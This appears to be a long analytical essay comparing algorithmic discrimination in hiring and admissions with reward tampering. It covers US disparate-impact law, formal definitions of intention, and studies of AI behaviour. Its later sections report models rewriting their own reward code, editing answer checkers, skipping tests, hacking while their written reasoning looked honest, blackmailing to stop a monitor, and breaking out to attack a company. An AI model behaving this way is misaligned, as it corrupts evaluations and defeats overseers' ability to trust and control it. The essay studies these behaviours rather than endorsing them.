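| October 2026 | The EEOC withdraws its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records |

The proposal to stop collecting demographic data on workers matters because disparate impact claims depend on such figures. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, notes that larger employers have filed them every year since 1966. When the EEOC announced the October vote, it added that employers could keep lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised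 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact because it concluded that it has no authority to allege discrimination without intent.

None of this repeals the 1991 amendment, because a president cannot change a statute by order. Private claimants can still sue, and Mobley's case has continued without the government's help. The EEOC had earlier supported him, citing guidance on algorithms that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025, weeks after the executive order, Lin allowed him to notify other older applicants so they could join his age claim. She treated Workday's use of AI to score and rank people as a single policy that affected them all. According to HR Dive,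 she held in March 2026 that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. Workday had argued that it does not, citing failed attempts in Congress to add that protection explicitly. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that issue early.

Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly runs its tools from the state. It also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with health problems by picking up signs such as medical leave. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the dispute over that claim was whether the claimant had permission to add the allegations, so the ruling doesn't establish that using such proxies is unlawful. Lin has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

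University applicants are in a weaker legal position than job applicants. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination by institutions that receive federal money, but its disparate impact test was in agency rules. The Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under those rules, so once the Education Department rescinded its rule, nobody could enforce the test against a university. Suppose an American university used the grade predictor from the earlier example, whose prediction flips for every applicant if her race changes. Under Title VI, an applicant would now have to show that the university meant to treat her differently because of race, and the university would reply that it only wanted accurate predictions.

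## Is reward tampering wrong because the agent seeks control?

A university accused of discrimination might reply that it only wanted accurate predictions. If reward tampering is wrong because of what the agent wants, a similar reply ought to be a complete defence to a charge of tampering. But Everitt and colleagues, who devised the diamond grid, define tampering without mentioning the agent's aims.

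### A definition without an aim

Their definition starts with conditions that the user assumes, perhaps implicitly, will hold. She hopes that under these conditions the agent's actual reward function will match the one she intended, at least eventually. In the diamond grid, the conditions are that the agent keeps off the two setting tiles and does not walk around the user. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

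Whether an agent has tampered doesn't depend on why it acted. In the formal version, the conditions are a set of combinations of state and action, so two agents that take the same step from the same square get the same verdict. Agents often move at random early in training. If a random step lands on the diamond tile, the agent has tampered, even though it wasn't trying to do anything.

Everitt and colleagues bring in the incentive only to explain why reward tampering is a concern. The tampering *problem*, as they call it, is that an agent may get more reward by tampering than by doing its task. This often gives a reward-maximising agent a reason to tamper, though it gains nothing by tampering if its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state. Similarly, traffic law defines speeding without mentioning lateness, although lateness explains why many people speed.

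Everitt also co-wrote the post on reward hacking in which Ward and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence. This definition does include an aim, so a recommender that doesn't try to influence its users' preferences is not manipulating them, even if their preferences change.

An agent can also seek control over its reward function without tampering. Suppose the grid contains two diamonds and one rock, and a wall keeps the agent away from the tiles. Under the reversed settings, the agent does best by delivering only the rock, for a reward of 1. Visiting the user first corrects the settings, so the agent can then deliver both diamonds for a reward of 2. A reward-maximising agent will therefore visit the user *in order to* change its own reward function. This breaks no condition, and the designer hoped the agent would do it.

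The incentive-based account has the same gap as the dependence-based one, because an agent can seek control of its reward without doing anything objectionable. The account must also specify which ways of getting control are improper, and the user's conditions do this for tampering.

### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

An agent can interfere with the reward function directly. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run any program by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to maximise its score. Everitt and colleagues also count interference with the feedback that trains the function as reward tampering. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which always gives it the maximum reward.

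An agent can also feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. A reward function relies on a relationship between its observations and what matters for the task. An agent tampers with the inputs if it changes that relationship more than the designer meant to allow.

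The definition has to allow some change in the relationship between the camera and the world, because an agent that shares a camera with its reward function changes that relationship whenever it turns its head. The definition also has to refer to what matters for the task. If an agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera, it changes the camera's relationship to the diamonds but not to the world as a whole, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

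In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can stick small pictures of diamonds on its lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If the agent shares its camera with the reward function, the pictures also block its own view, which gives it some reason to keep the lens clear. It doesn't have that reason if the reward function has its own camera. Input tampering is harder to study than function tampering because a designer can feed a reward function any input and look at the output, but she can't put the world into every possible state to find out what the camera would report.

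The line between tampering and gaming is hard to draw. Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from tampering, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false inputs fool the reward function. Presumably they mean to exclude only gaming that leaves the reward process unchanged. The boat race in OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* is a clear example of such gaming. Players scored points by hitting targets along the course, and an agent found a lagoon where it could score highly without finishing the race. It exploited the scoring rule but did not change how the game kept score.

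Pursuing reward is not tampering either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A student who writes what she thinks the examiner likes is a reward-seeker in this sense, but she has not altered her marks. A model tampers only if it changes the grader, the evidence the grader receives or the feedback.

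A model can also tamper without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a coding model that always tells the testing software to skip difficult tests. It does this from a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. If those tests determine its reward, and the user assumed they would all run, the habit fits Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering.

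### When does an agent intend an outcome?

An incentive is a property of a task, but "seeking control" suggests that the agent has an intention. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention for AI systems. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls finding one an open problem, and notes that a leading textbook on multiagent systems describes the attempt as "the road to hell".

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention for agents that maximise expected utility in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends to affect a variable if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had the variable taken the same value whatever the agent did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revise this definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing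 that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To put numbers on this, suppose that the garage is worthless to Bob, the insurance pays 10, and the fire also destroys his uninsured bicycle, worth 2. Starting the fire is then worth 8 to him. The value of *not* starting it depends on what would happen anyway:

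| What happens even without a fire | Value to Bob of not starting one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The insurer pays | 10 |
| Alice loses her car | 0 |
| Bob loses his bicycle | −2 |

Only the payment makes not starting a fire at least as good as starting one, so Bob intends to collect the payment but not to destroy the car or the bicycle. Lawyers also use a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects that a person knows are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. The US Supreme Court used something closer to the narrow notion in *Feeney*.

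People often act for several reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb and gains 50 from each of two people's deaths. If either person were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. Both definitions therefore allow the test to treat several outcomes as guaranteed at once. If both people were going to die anyway, the bomb would gain Louis nothing, so he intends both deaths. The set of outcomes may not include anything unnecessary, so he does not count as intending to break any crockery the bomb breaks.

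The same test applies to the earlier agent, which could work for a reward of 1 or tamper for 10. If it worked and its reward function changed anyway, it would also receive 10, so an agent that tampers intends to change the function. It does not intend to lose its output, because working without producing anything would earn it 0.

Ward and colleagues' main revision to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention excludes outcomes that depend on luck. Under the older definition, an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. For a recommender system that maximises viewing time, the best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the system cannot bring about. The older definition implies that the system intends this lucky result rather than the viewing its recommendations cause. The revised definition applies the test separately to different circumstances,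 and it excludes the sleeping user because the app would have kept running whatever the system recommended. An agent can therefore intend only what it believes it can influence, so a grade predictor with accurate beliefs about its situation cannot intend anything about an applicant's race.

Ward and colleagues then prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, which exists when influencing a variable is a way for a decision to change utility. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, one can choose the functions and probabilities so that the agent does intend an outcome there. Bob's diagram contains three paths:

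fire → payment → Bob's utility

fire → bicycle → Bob's utility

fire → Alice's car

The last one stops at the car, so Bob can have neither an intention nor a control incentive there. But the bicycle shows that an incentive and an intention are different, even though they share a graphical test. The fire would be worth 10 to Bob instead of 8 if the bicycle survived, so he has a control incentive over the bicycle, but he does not intend to lose it. The incentive covers unwelcome effects as well as the ones that explain his choice. Similarly, an agent might cross a setting tile on its way to a large reward even though the flip reduces its total reward. It would be tampering and have a control incentive over the setting, but it would not intend the flip.

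What an agent intends also depends on how one draws the model. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, then on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable stands for both, that person intends his death. Likewise, an agent that flips a tile for reward intends the flip, but whether it intends to break the user's condition depends on whether the model has separate variables for the two.

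### What is a trained model after?

A designer can look for a control incentive before training a model, but the trained model may not be optimal, and it may not pursue reward at all. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward mostly shapes an agent's habits. Reward for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever routines led the agent to recognise rubbish and go towards it, but the agent doesn't necessarily come to value the reward.

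In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin, or at least that the coin alone was not its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route. A control incentive over a reward function likewise shows what training might encourage, but it doesn't establish what the trained model is trying to do.

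Højmark and colleagues test for the aim more directly. They give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and measure how far each copy's behaviour follows its belief. The method doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid modification. But it does test counterfactual dependence, and in principle the same test could show whether an employer's decision depends on a belief about an applicant's sex. An investigator may therefore need evidence of dependence to show that a model has an aim, so dependence and aim are not as separate as they look.

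Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test of intention, under which a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when somebody guarantees that outcome. They prove that the test agrees with their main definition if the system makes the best possible choice whenever an outcome is guaranteed and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so. Real systems do not meet these conditions, and without them the test can be far too generous. It would count a thermostat as intending to warm the room, because the thermostat turns the heating off if another heater keeps the room warm. The test can also be too strict. It would miss a clumsy agent's intention to set a tile correctly if the agent kept visiting the tile after somebody else had set it.

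*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids assuming optimal behaviour by using a graded measure. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by supposing that it acts at random. For example, a mouse that turns towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the best prediction based on the goal has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69, but so does one that always runs away from it, so the score is a better measure of how systematic the behaviour is than of what the mouse wants.

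Even a perfect test of intention would not settle whether software can do wrong. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, discuss agents that learn by trial and error and then look up an action for each situation without planning. They borrow a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that a person acts intending a result if he wants it, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, and people often act intentionally out of habit. A sceptic might compare such an agent to a sleepwalker, whom the law can excuse because he was unaware of what he was doing.

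But intention isn't enough for wrongdoing. A fox that digs under a fence to reach the hens acts intentionally but wrongs nobody. A wrongdoer presumably must also be able to recognise that others have claims on it, and none of these definitions requires that ability.

One could look for the intention in the designer instead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies this approach to deception, using the test of whether an algorithm works the way it does because of the outcome it causes. This test would cover a company that builds a recommender to change its users' tastes, but not the usual case of tampering, which the designer didn't intend. If neither the software nor its designer has a wrongful aim, an account based on aims implies that nobody did anything wrong, however much damage the tampering does.

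### Four cases compared

| | With an aim | Without an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | An employer adopts a height rule to keep women out: wrong | A predictor lowers an applicant's grade because of her race: wrong, unless something justifies the dependence |
| Tampering | The diamond agent flips a tile to get more reward: dangerous | A coding model skips difficult tests out of habit: dangerous |

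In these examples, removing the aim changes neither the verdict on tampering nor the verdict on discrimination. If the proposed contrast were right, it would change only the verdict on tampering. Discrimination does look worse than tampering here, but this may be only because the discrimination examples have victims. The diamond agent only spoils a test, and the coding model has not yet harmed anyone.

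Suppose a hospital uses software to manage its wards and rewards it for low levels of reported pain. The software learns not to send the pain questionnaire to the patients who suffer most, because this raises its reward. In another hospital, the same software closes any questionnaire that a patient leaves idle for a minute, and the patients in most pain are the slowest to answer. Both systems tamper with the inputs to their reward, but only the first does so to gain reward. In both hospitals, patients' pain goes unnoticed, and they can reasonably say that their hospital has wronged them. If disabled patients also tend to answer slowly, the second hospital's tampering may be indirect discrimination as well.

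Dependence can also be harmless, as with the minimum driving age, and so can tampering, as when an agent corrects the reversed settings by stepping once on each tile.

When tampering or discrimination is systematic, the people who lose out have a complaint, whatever the aim. Accidental tampering may seem more innocent than unintentional discrimination when a single slip is compared with a standing bias. A call-centre worker who deletes a customer's rating by pressing the wrong key has only made a mistake, whereas deleting bad ratings to protect his bonus would be cheating. But a clerk who accidentally loses one Black applicant's form hasn't discriminated either. A biased employer is more like a worker whose careless routine regularly loses complaints, or a model that regularly skips difficult tests.

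Blame doesn't require an aim either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an agent's blameworthiness for an outcome by how much less likely another action would have made it and how much more that action would have cost:

blameworthiness = reduction in probability × (N − extra cost) / N

The larger N is, the less the cost of prevention reduces blame. Suppose a company releases a hiring tool that has a 50% chance of discriminating, when an audit costing 2 units would have reduced this to 10%. If N is 10, the company's blameworthiness is (0.5 − 0.1) × (10 − 2)/10, or 0.32. The same calculation would apply to a company whose software might tamper with the tests its customers rely on. A company also can't excuse itself by never looking into the risk, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities it ought to have had, just as they would for a driver who feels safe after several beers.

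Discrimination and reward tampering can each occur with or without an aim, so the proposed contrast describes only the typical cases. Unconscious bias and careless software are familiar kinds of discrimination, while most discussions of tampering involve an agent that is trying to get more reward.

An agent's aims do matter when a designer chooses a remedy. If an agent flips a tile to gain reward and the designer walls off the tile, the agent still has a reason to look for another way to get the same result. If it only stepped on the tile by accident, the wall may be enough. Everitt and colleagues try to remove the incentive because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get past most defences. Similarly, if a court strikes down a height rule, an employer who adopted it to keep women out may replace it with a strength test, while an employer who never thought about women has no such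 reason to.

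## What do tests of AI models show about dependence and aims?

Researchers can find out fairly easily whether a decision by a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, depends on race or sex. They can give the model the same résumé twice with different names, and its first answer cannot affect its second, whereas a human manager would remember the first résumé. It is much harder to find out what a model is aiming at, if it aims at anything, and researchers have looked for aims behind tampering more than behind discrimination.

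### Changing only the name

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models would recommend job candidates for interviews, using 111 real résumés from information technology. It covered commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and four downloadable models. Each candidate's name suggested that they were Black or white and male or female, and the prompts warned against discrimination. With a bare description of the task, the downloadable models recommended Black and white candidates for interviews at rates within about 2 percentage points of each other. When the prompt added that the employer was Meta and described its culture, the gap grew to as much as 11 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite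 racial gap among human employers.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test. Their system uses a few applications to list features that might affect a model's decisions, then writes two versions of each application that differ in one feature. They ran it on seven models with 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The effects they report range from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured the minority group.

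The statistic compares how many applications flip from rejection to approval with how many flip the other way. This keeps random changes in a model's decisions from looking like bias, but it can also hide bias. A model that favored women for some jobs and men for an equal number of others would show no overall effect, even though many of its decisions depended on sex.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 29 models and 177 occupations. Its invented candidate profiles state race, sex and disability outright. The 20 models with the usual training in human norms and preferences selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without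 a disability. These figures are relative, so a model that selected 50% of the men would select 56.5% of the women.

Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after that training, which is meant to make models behave well. The advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large afterwards, and the penalty for disability was two and a half times as large, so much of the dependence came from this stage of training.

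*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant difference in hiring rates by race or sex for any model it tested. But Karvonen and Marks could make such a difference appear by describing the employer, so a null result under one prompt is weak evidence about results under another. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations that include bias. This suggests that little changed between the two models, but either could still be biased.

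When two versions of a résumé differ only in the name, a systematic difference in decisions must come from the name or from what the model infers from it, so the decisions depend counterfactually on the name. But the test covers only the direct path from a perceived trait to the decision. If race affected which school an applicant attended, the test would miss that effect because both versions list the same school. Automated rewriting can also change more than it should, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate features for that reason.

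The same flips could have different causes. A model might favour Black candidates because its training text linked certain names with praise, because it was trying to make up for past discrimination, or because people had rated such answers highly. Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description to see whether they triggered the gap. The gap stayed about the same, so those phrases were probably not the trigger, but the model's aim remains unknown.

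In another test, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise particular features and to keep this out of its reasoning. Their system caught 34 of the 40 secret biases. It would have reported an accidental preference the same way, because it checks only the model's decisions and what the reasoning mentions.

### Reasoning that leaves out race

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal their aims. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, the same model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. In one pair of replies, it called a debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem for one applicant but said good credit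 outweighed the same ratio for the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the replies where the decision flipped.

Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of unaltered applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it mentioned a trait only to call it irrelevant, and the system counted that as a mention too. A mention therefore doesn't show that the trait affected the decision, and a trait can affect the decision without being mentioned. We would also expect a model to leave a trait out of its reasoning whether it had no discriminatory aim or was hiding one.

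Researchers can avoid relying on the written reasoning by measuring activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and treated the difference between the averages as a "race direction". They then edited the activations while the model read a résumé:

new activation = old activation − (position along the race direction − midpoint) × race direction

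If an activation is at 7 along that direction and the midpoint between the two groups is 4, the edit moves it back by 3 and changes nothing else. A similar edit removes information about sex. With both edits, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always fell below 2.5. The edits also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also worked on résumés without names that indicated race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one, and models favoured the graduates of the Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige, so this preference alone could reflect either prestige or race. But the edit was built from names in a separate set of texts, and it still reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were responding to race.

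This is better evidence of direct discrimination than the name test, because it shows that a representation of race affects the decision. It still isn't evidence of an aim, because an employer with an unconscious bias also represents the applicant's race, and removing that representation would change his decisions too.

### Models that interfere with their tests

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In a small share of later trials, it rewrote the code that computed its own reward, although nobody had trained it to do that. Most researchers now measure reward hacking as a whole, so their figures combine tampering and gaming. For example, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) counts both programs that interfere with the tests by stopping before any can run and programs that contain the expected answers but don't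 interfere with the tests.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a clearer case of tampering. Models solve number puzzles and can edit the file that checks their answers so that it accepts anything. Two Qwen models used this loophole nearly every time when the training prompt mentioned it, but almost never did when the researchers removed the mention from the prompt after training.

Instructions not to cheat have less predictable effects. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models describes models exploiting bugs in its scoring code and subverting the set-up of tasks. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the rates from one task under different instructions:

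| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Other tests give much lower rates, but the rates vary with the model, the task and the prompt. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking by all three commercial coding agents it examined, and far more of it on ambiguous problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that on coding problems with no honest solution, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time, or 20% when told not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45% of the time, or 37.5% when told not to. But Rogero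 reports that METR found Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at another set of tasks.

These evaluations also differ from the diamond grid in that the score usually doesn't train the model, so a model that changes the scoring code corrupts a measurement rather than its own reward. The training experiments fit the definition of reward tampering more closely.

Models often write openly about hacking. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, and Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that wrote "Let's hack" during training. METR adds that models disavow cheating when asked about it, which makes it unlikely that they cheat because they don't know what the user wants.

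The contrast with the 63 silent résumé decisions makes tampering look deliberate and discrimination look accidental. But Karvonen and Marks suggest another explanation for the silence. A model can judge a résumé without reasoning step by step, so it can make up a plausible justification afterwards. It usually has to plan to get past a test, and the plan shows up in its reasoning.

Models can also tamper without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on coding tasks with loopholes. In several runs, the model worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then submitted a hack.

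A model's persistence is better evidence of an aim than its written reasoning. Rogero describes coding agents that looked for another way to get an answer after their developers blocked the first. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. Trying one means after another suggests that the models were pursuing a result, though stealing answers isn't tampering with a reward process.

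A hiring model that infers race from an applicant's college after names are removed is not reacting to a failed attempt, though it may seem persistent in the same way. The success of a single edit suggests that names and colleges trigger the same representation of race.

### When cheating is allowed

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which models learned different things from the same act, cheating on coding tasks. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. As Jose and Stastny describe the results, models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, models still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misconduct.

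Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems whose tests contained errors. They trained the model five times with permission to cheat and five times without. The permission read, in part, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested the models for misconduct such as using blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct. Models that had cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

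This result supports the incentive-based account less than it might seem to. The experiment varied whether the shortcut was forbidden but not the incentive, since cheating earned the same reward with or without permission. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, a permitted shortcut is not tampering, because it breaks none of the user's conditions. The experiment therefore suggests that models learn something from breaking a rule that they do not learn from taking the same shortcut with approval.

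That explanation assumes that the meaning of the prompt matters, and *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. The researchers trained models on examples of cheating, and instructions that encouraged cheating during training made the models cheat less later. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the technique does more than tie a behaviour to whatever words precede it.

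But a prompt's wording seems to matter apart from its meaning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well in ordinary tests but badly when a new prompt resembled the one from training, even if it meant the opposite. They trained models on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller when the examples came from the model itself.

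Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar trigger. They trained a Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports, under a prompt that asked for such advice. When a user later typed that prompt, 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 0.1% when the training had used an invented token that users cannot type. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the bad behaviour instead of deleting it. So an inoculated model may have learned when to misbehave, whether or not it also learned that the act was innocent.

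The protection from inoculation also varies. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 49.8% without countermeasures and between 23% and 45% after inoculation, depending on the prompt. Golechha and colleagues got their models to cheat reliably, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. Average misconduct was highest with the prompt that invited cheating, but one of the researchers agreed in a discussion of the results that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup, Claude Mythos Preview.

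Jose and Stastny tried to change the meaning of cheating in another way. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model came to defend hacking in interviews and debates, and rated its own hacks more favourably. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents or the permission. A model's stated opinion of an act is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from performing it.

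These studies did not include the matching experiment on discrimination. Researchers could train one model to prefer women when casting a female role in a play, train another to prefer women when hiring accountants, and test whether only the second becomes biased in other situations. If only the second did, discrimination and tampering would have something in common that does not depend on aims.

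### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural test of intention to GPT-4. They guaranteed an outcome and checked whether the model changed its behaviour. In one conversation, a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get him to seek help.

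In another conversation, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". The test therefore detects outcomes that a model pursues as a means to something else, as well as its final goals.

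Their last example shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. A naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. The examples are also single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often a model has a given intention.

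Tests for discrimination and reward tampering would have the same problem. A researcher could tell a hiring model that the company already employs as many women as men, and see whether its preference for women disappears. But telling it this also draws attention to sex, which might make the model more careful. With a coding model, the researcher could arrange for every test to pass and see whether the model still alters the tests. This works better if the model can learn that they pass by running them, because then nobody has to mention cheating.

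Rogero also reports an experiment in which Højmark and colleagues changed what OpenAI's o3 believed about its grader. When the grader's preferences conflicted with human instructions, o3 favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as its training went on. This is good evidence that o3 was responding to what it expected the grader to reward, but it doesn't show that this expectation caused any particular act of tampering.

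### Different wrongs or different experiments?

In the hiring studies, the model has nothing to gain from preferring one candidate's race or sex. In the tampering studies, the model can earn a score, and in some of them it cannot succeed honestly. Unsurprisingly, then, the hiring studies mostly find dependence, while the tampering studies often find something that looks like an aim.

A fairer comparison would give the hiring model a goal that discrimination would help it achieve. The model could choose staff for the restaurant owner with racist customers while a researcher varied the customers' prejudices and kept the candidates the same. If the model excluded Black candidates only when doing so raised profits, that would be evidence of an aim.

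Researchers would also need to look for tampering that serves no aim. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that learned from examples of exploits. When told to look for new kinds of exploit, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the tasks, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but GPT-OSS was more inclined to. Its cheating may have served the aim of passing, or it may just have been copying the examples. Changing the payoff could help separate these explanations, because copying out of habit should continue when cheating no longer improves the score.

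For now, the evidence supports only part of the proposed contrast. Language models' decisions can depend on race and sex without any sign of an aim in their reasoning, and some models cheat in ways that are hard to explain without one. But the hiring studies didn't test for an aim, so they can't show that models discriminate without one. Tampering also doesn't always reflect an aim, since a model can pick up the behaviour from a prompt or from examples.

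## Who is wronged, and what are they owed?

Nobody won or lost a job in the hiring experiments, and nobody relied on the code from the tampering experiments. Outside a laboratory, both discrimination and reward tampering can leave someone with a complaint. Settling it requires knowing whose complaint it is and what would put things right.

### The rejected applicant and her group

Suppose an employer scores 100 programmers by the earlier formula, which takes 5 points off for being a woman, and hires the ten with the highest scores. Without the deduction, three of the rejected women would have reached the top ten, so those three lost a job because of their sex. The other women who applied lost points but would not have been hired anyway, and women who never applied lost neither points nor a job.

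In *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, Moreau distinguishes personal wrongs from group wrongs. A personal wrong gives someone a claim to something in particular, such as a job or a work schedule that leaves time for prayer. A group wrong gives no single member a claim of that kind, and the remedy is to change the practice. For Moreau, wronging a group means wronging each of its members, not injuring the group as a separate being.

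One of Moreau's examples is a set of athletics rules that kept women with naturally high levels of certain hormones out of women's races unless they took hormone supplements. The runners Dutee Chand and Caster Semenya each had a personal claim to race. She argues that the rules also helped keep down women from the Global South in general, who could demand new rules but not a place in a race.

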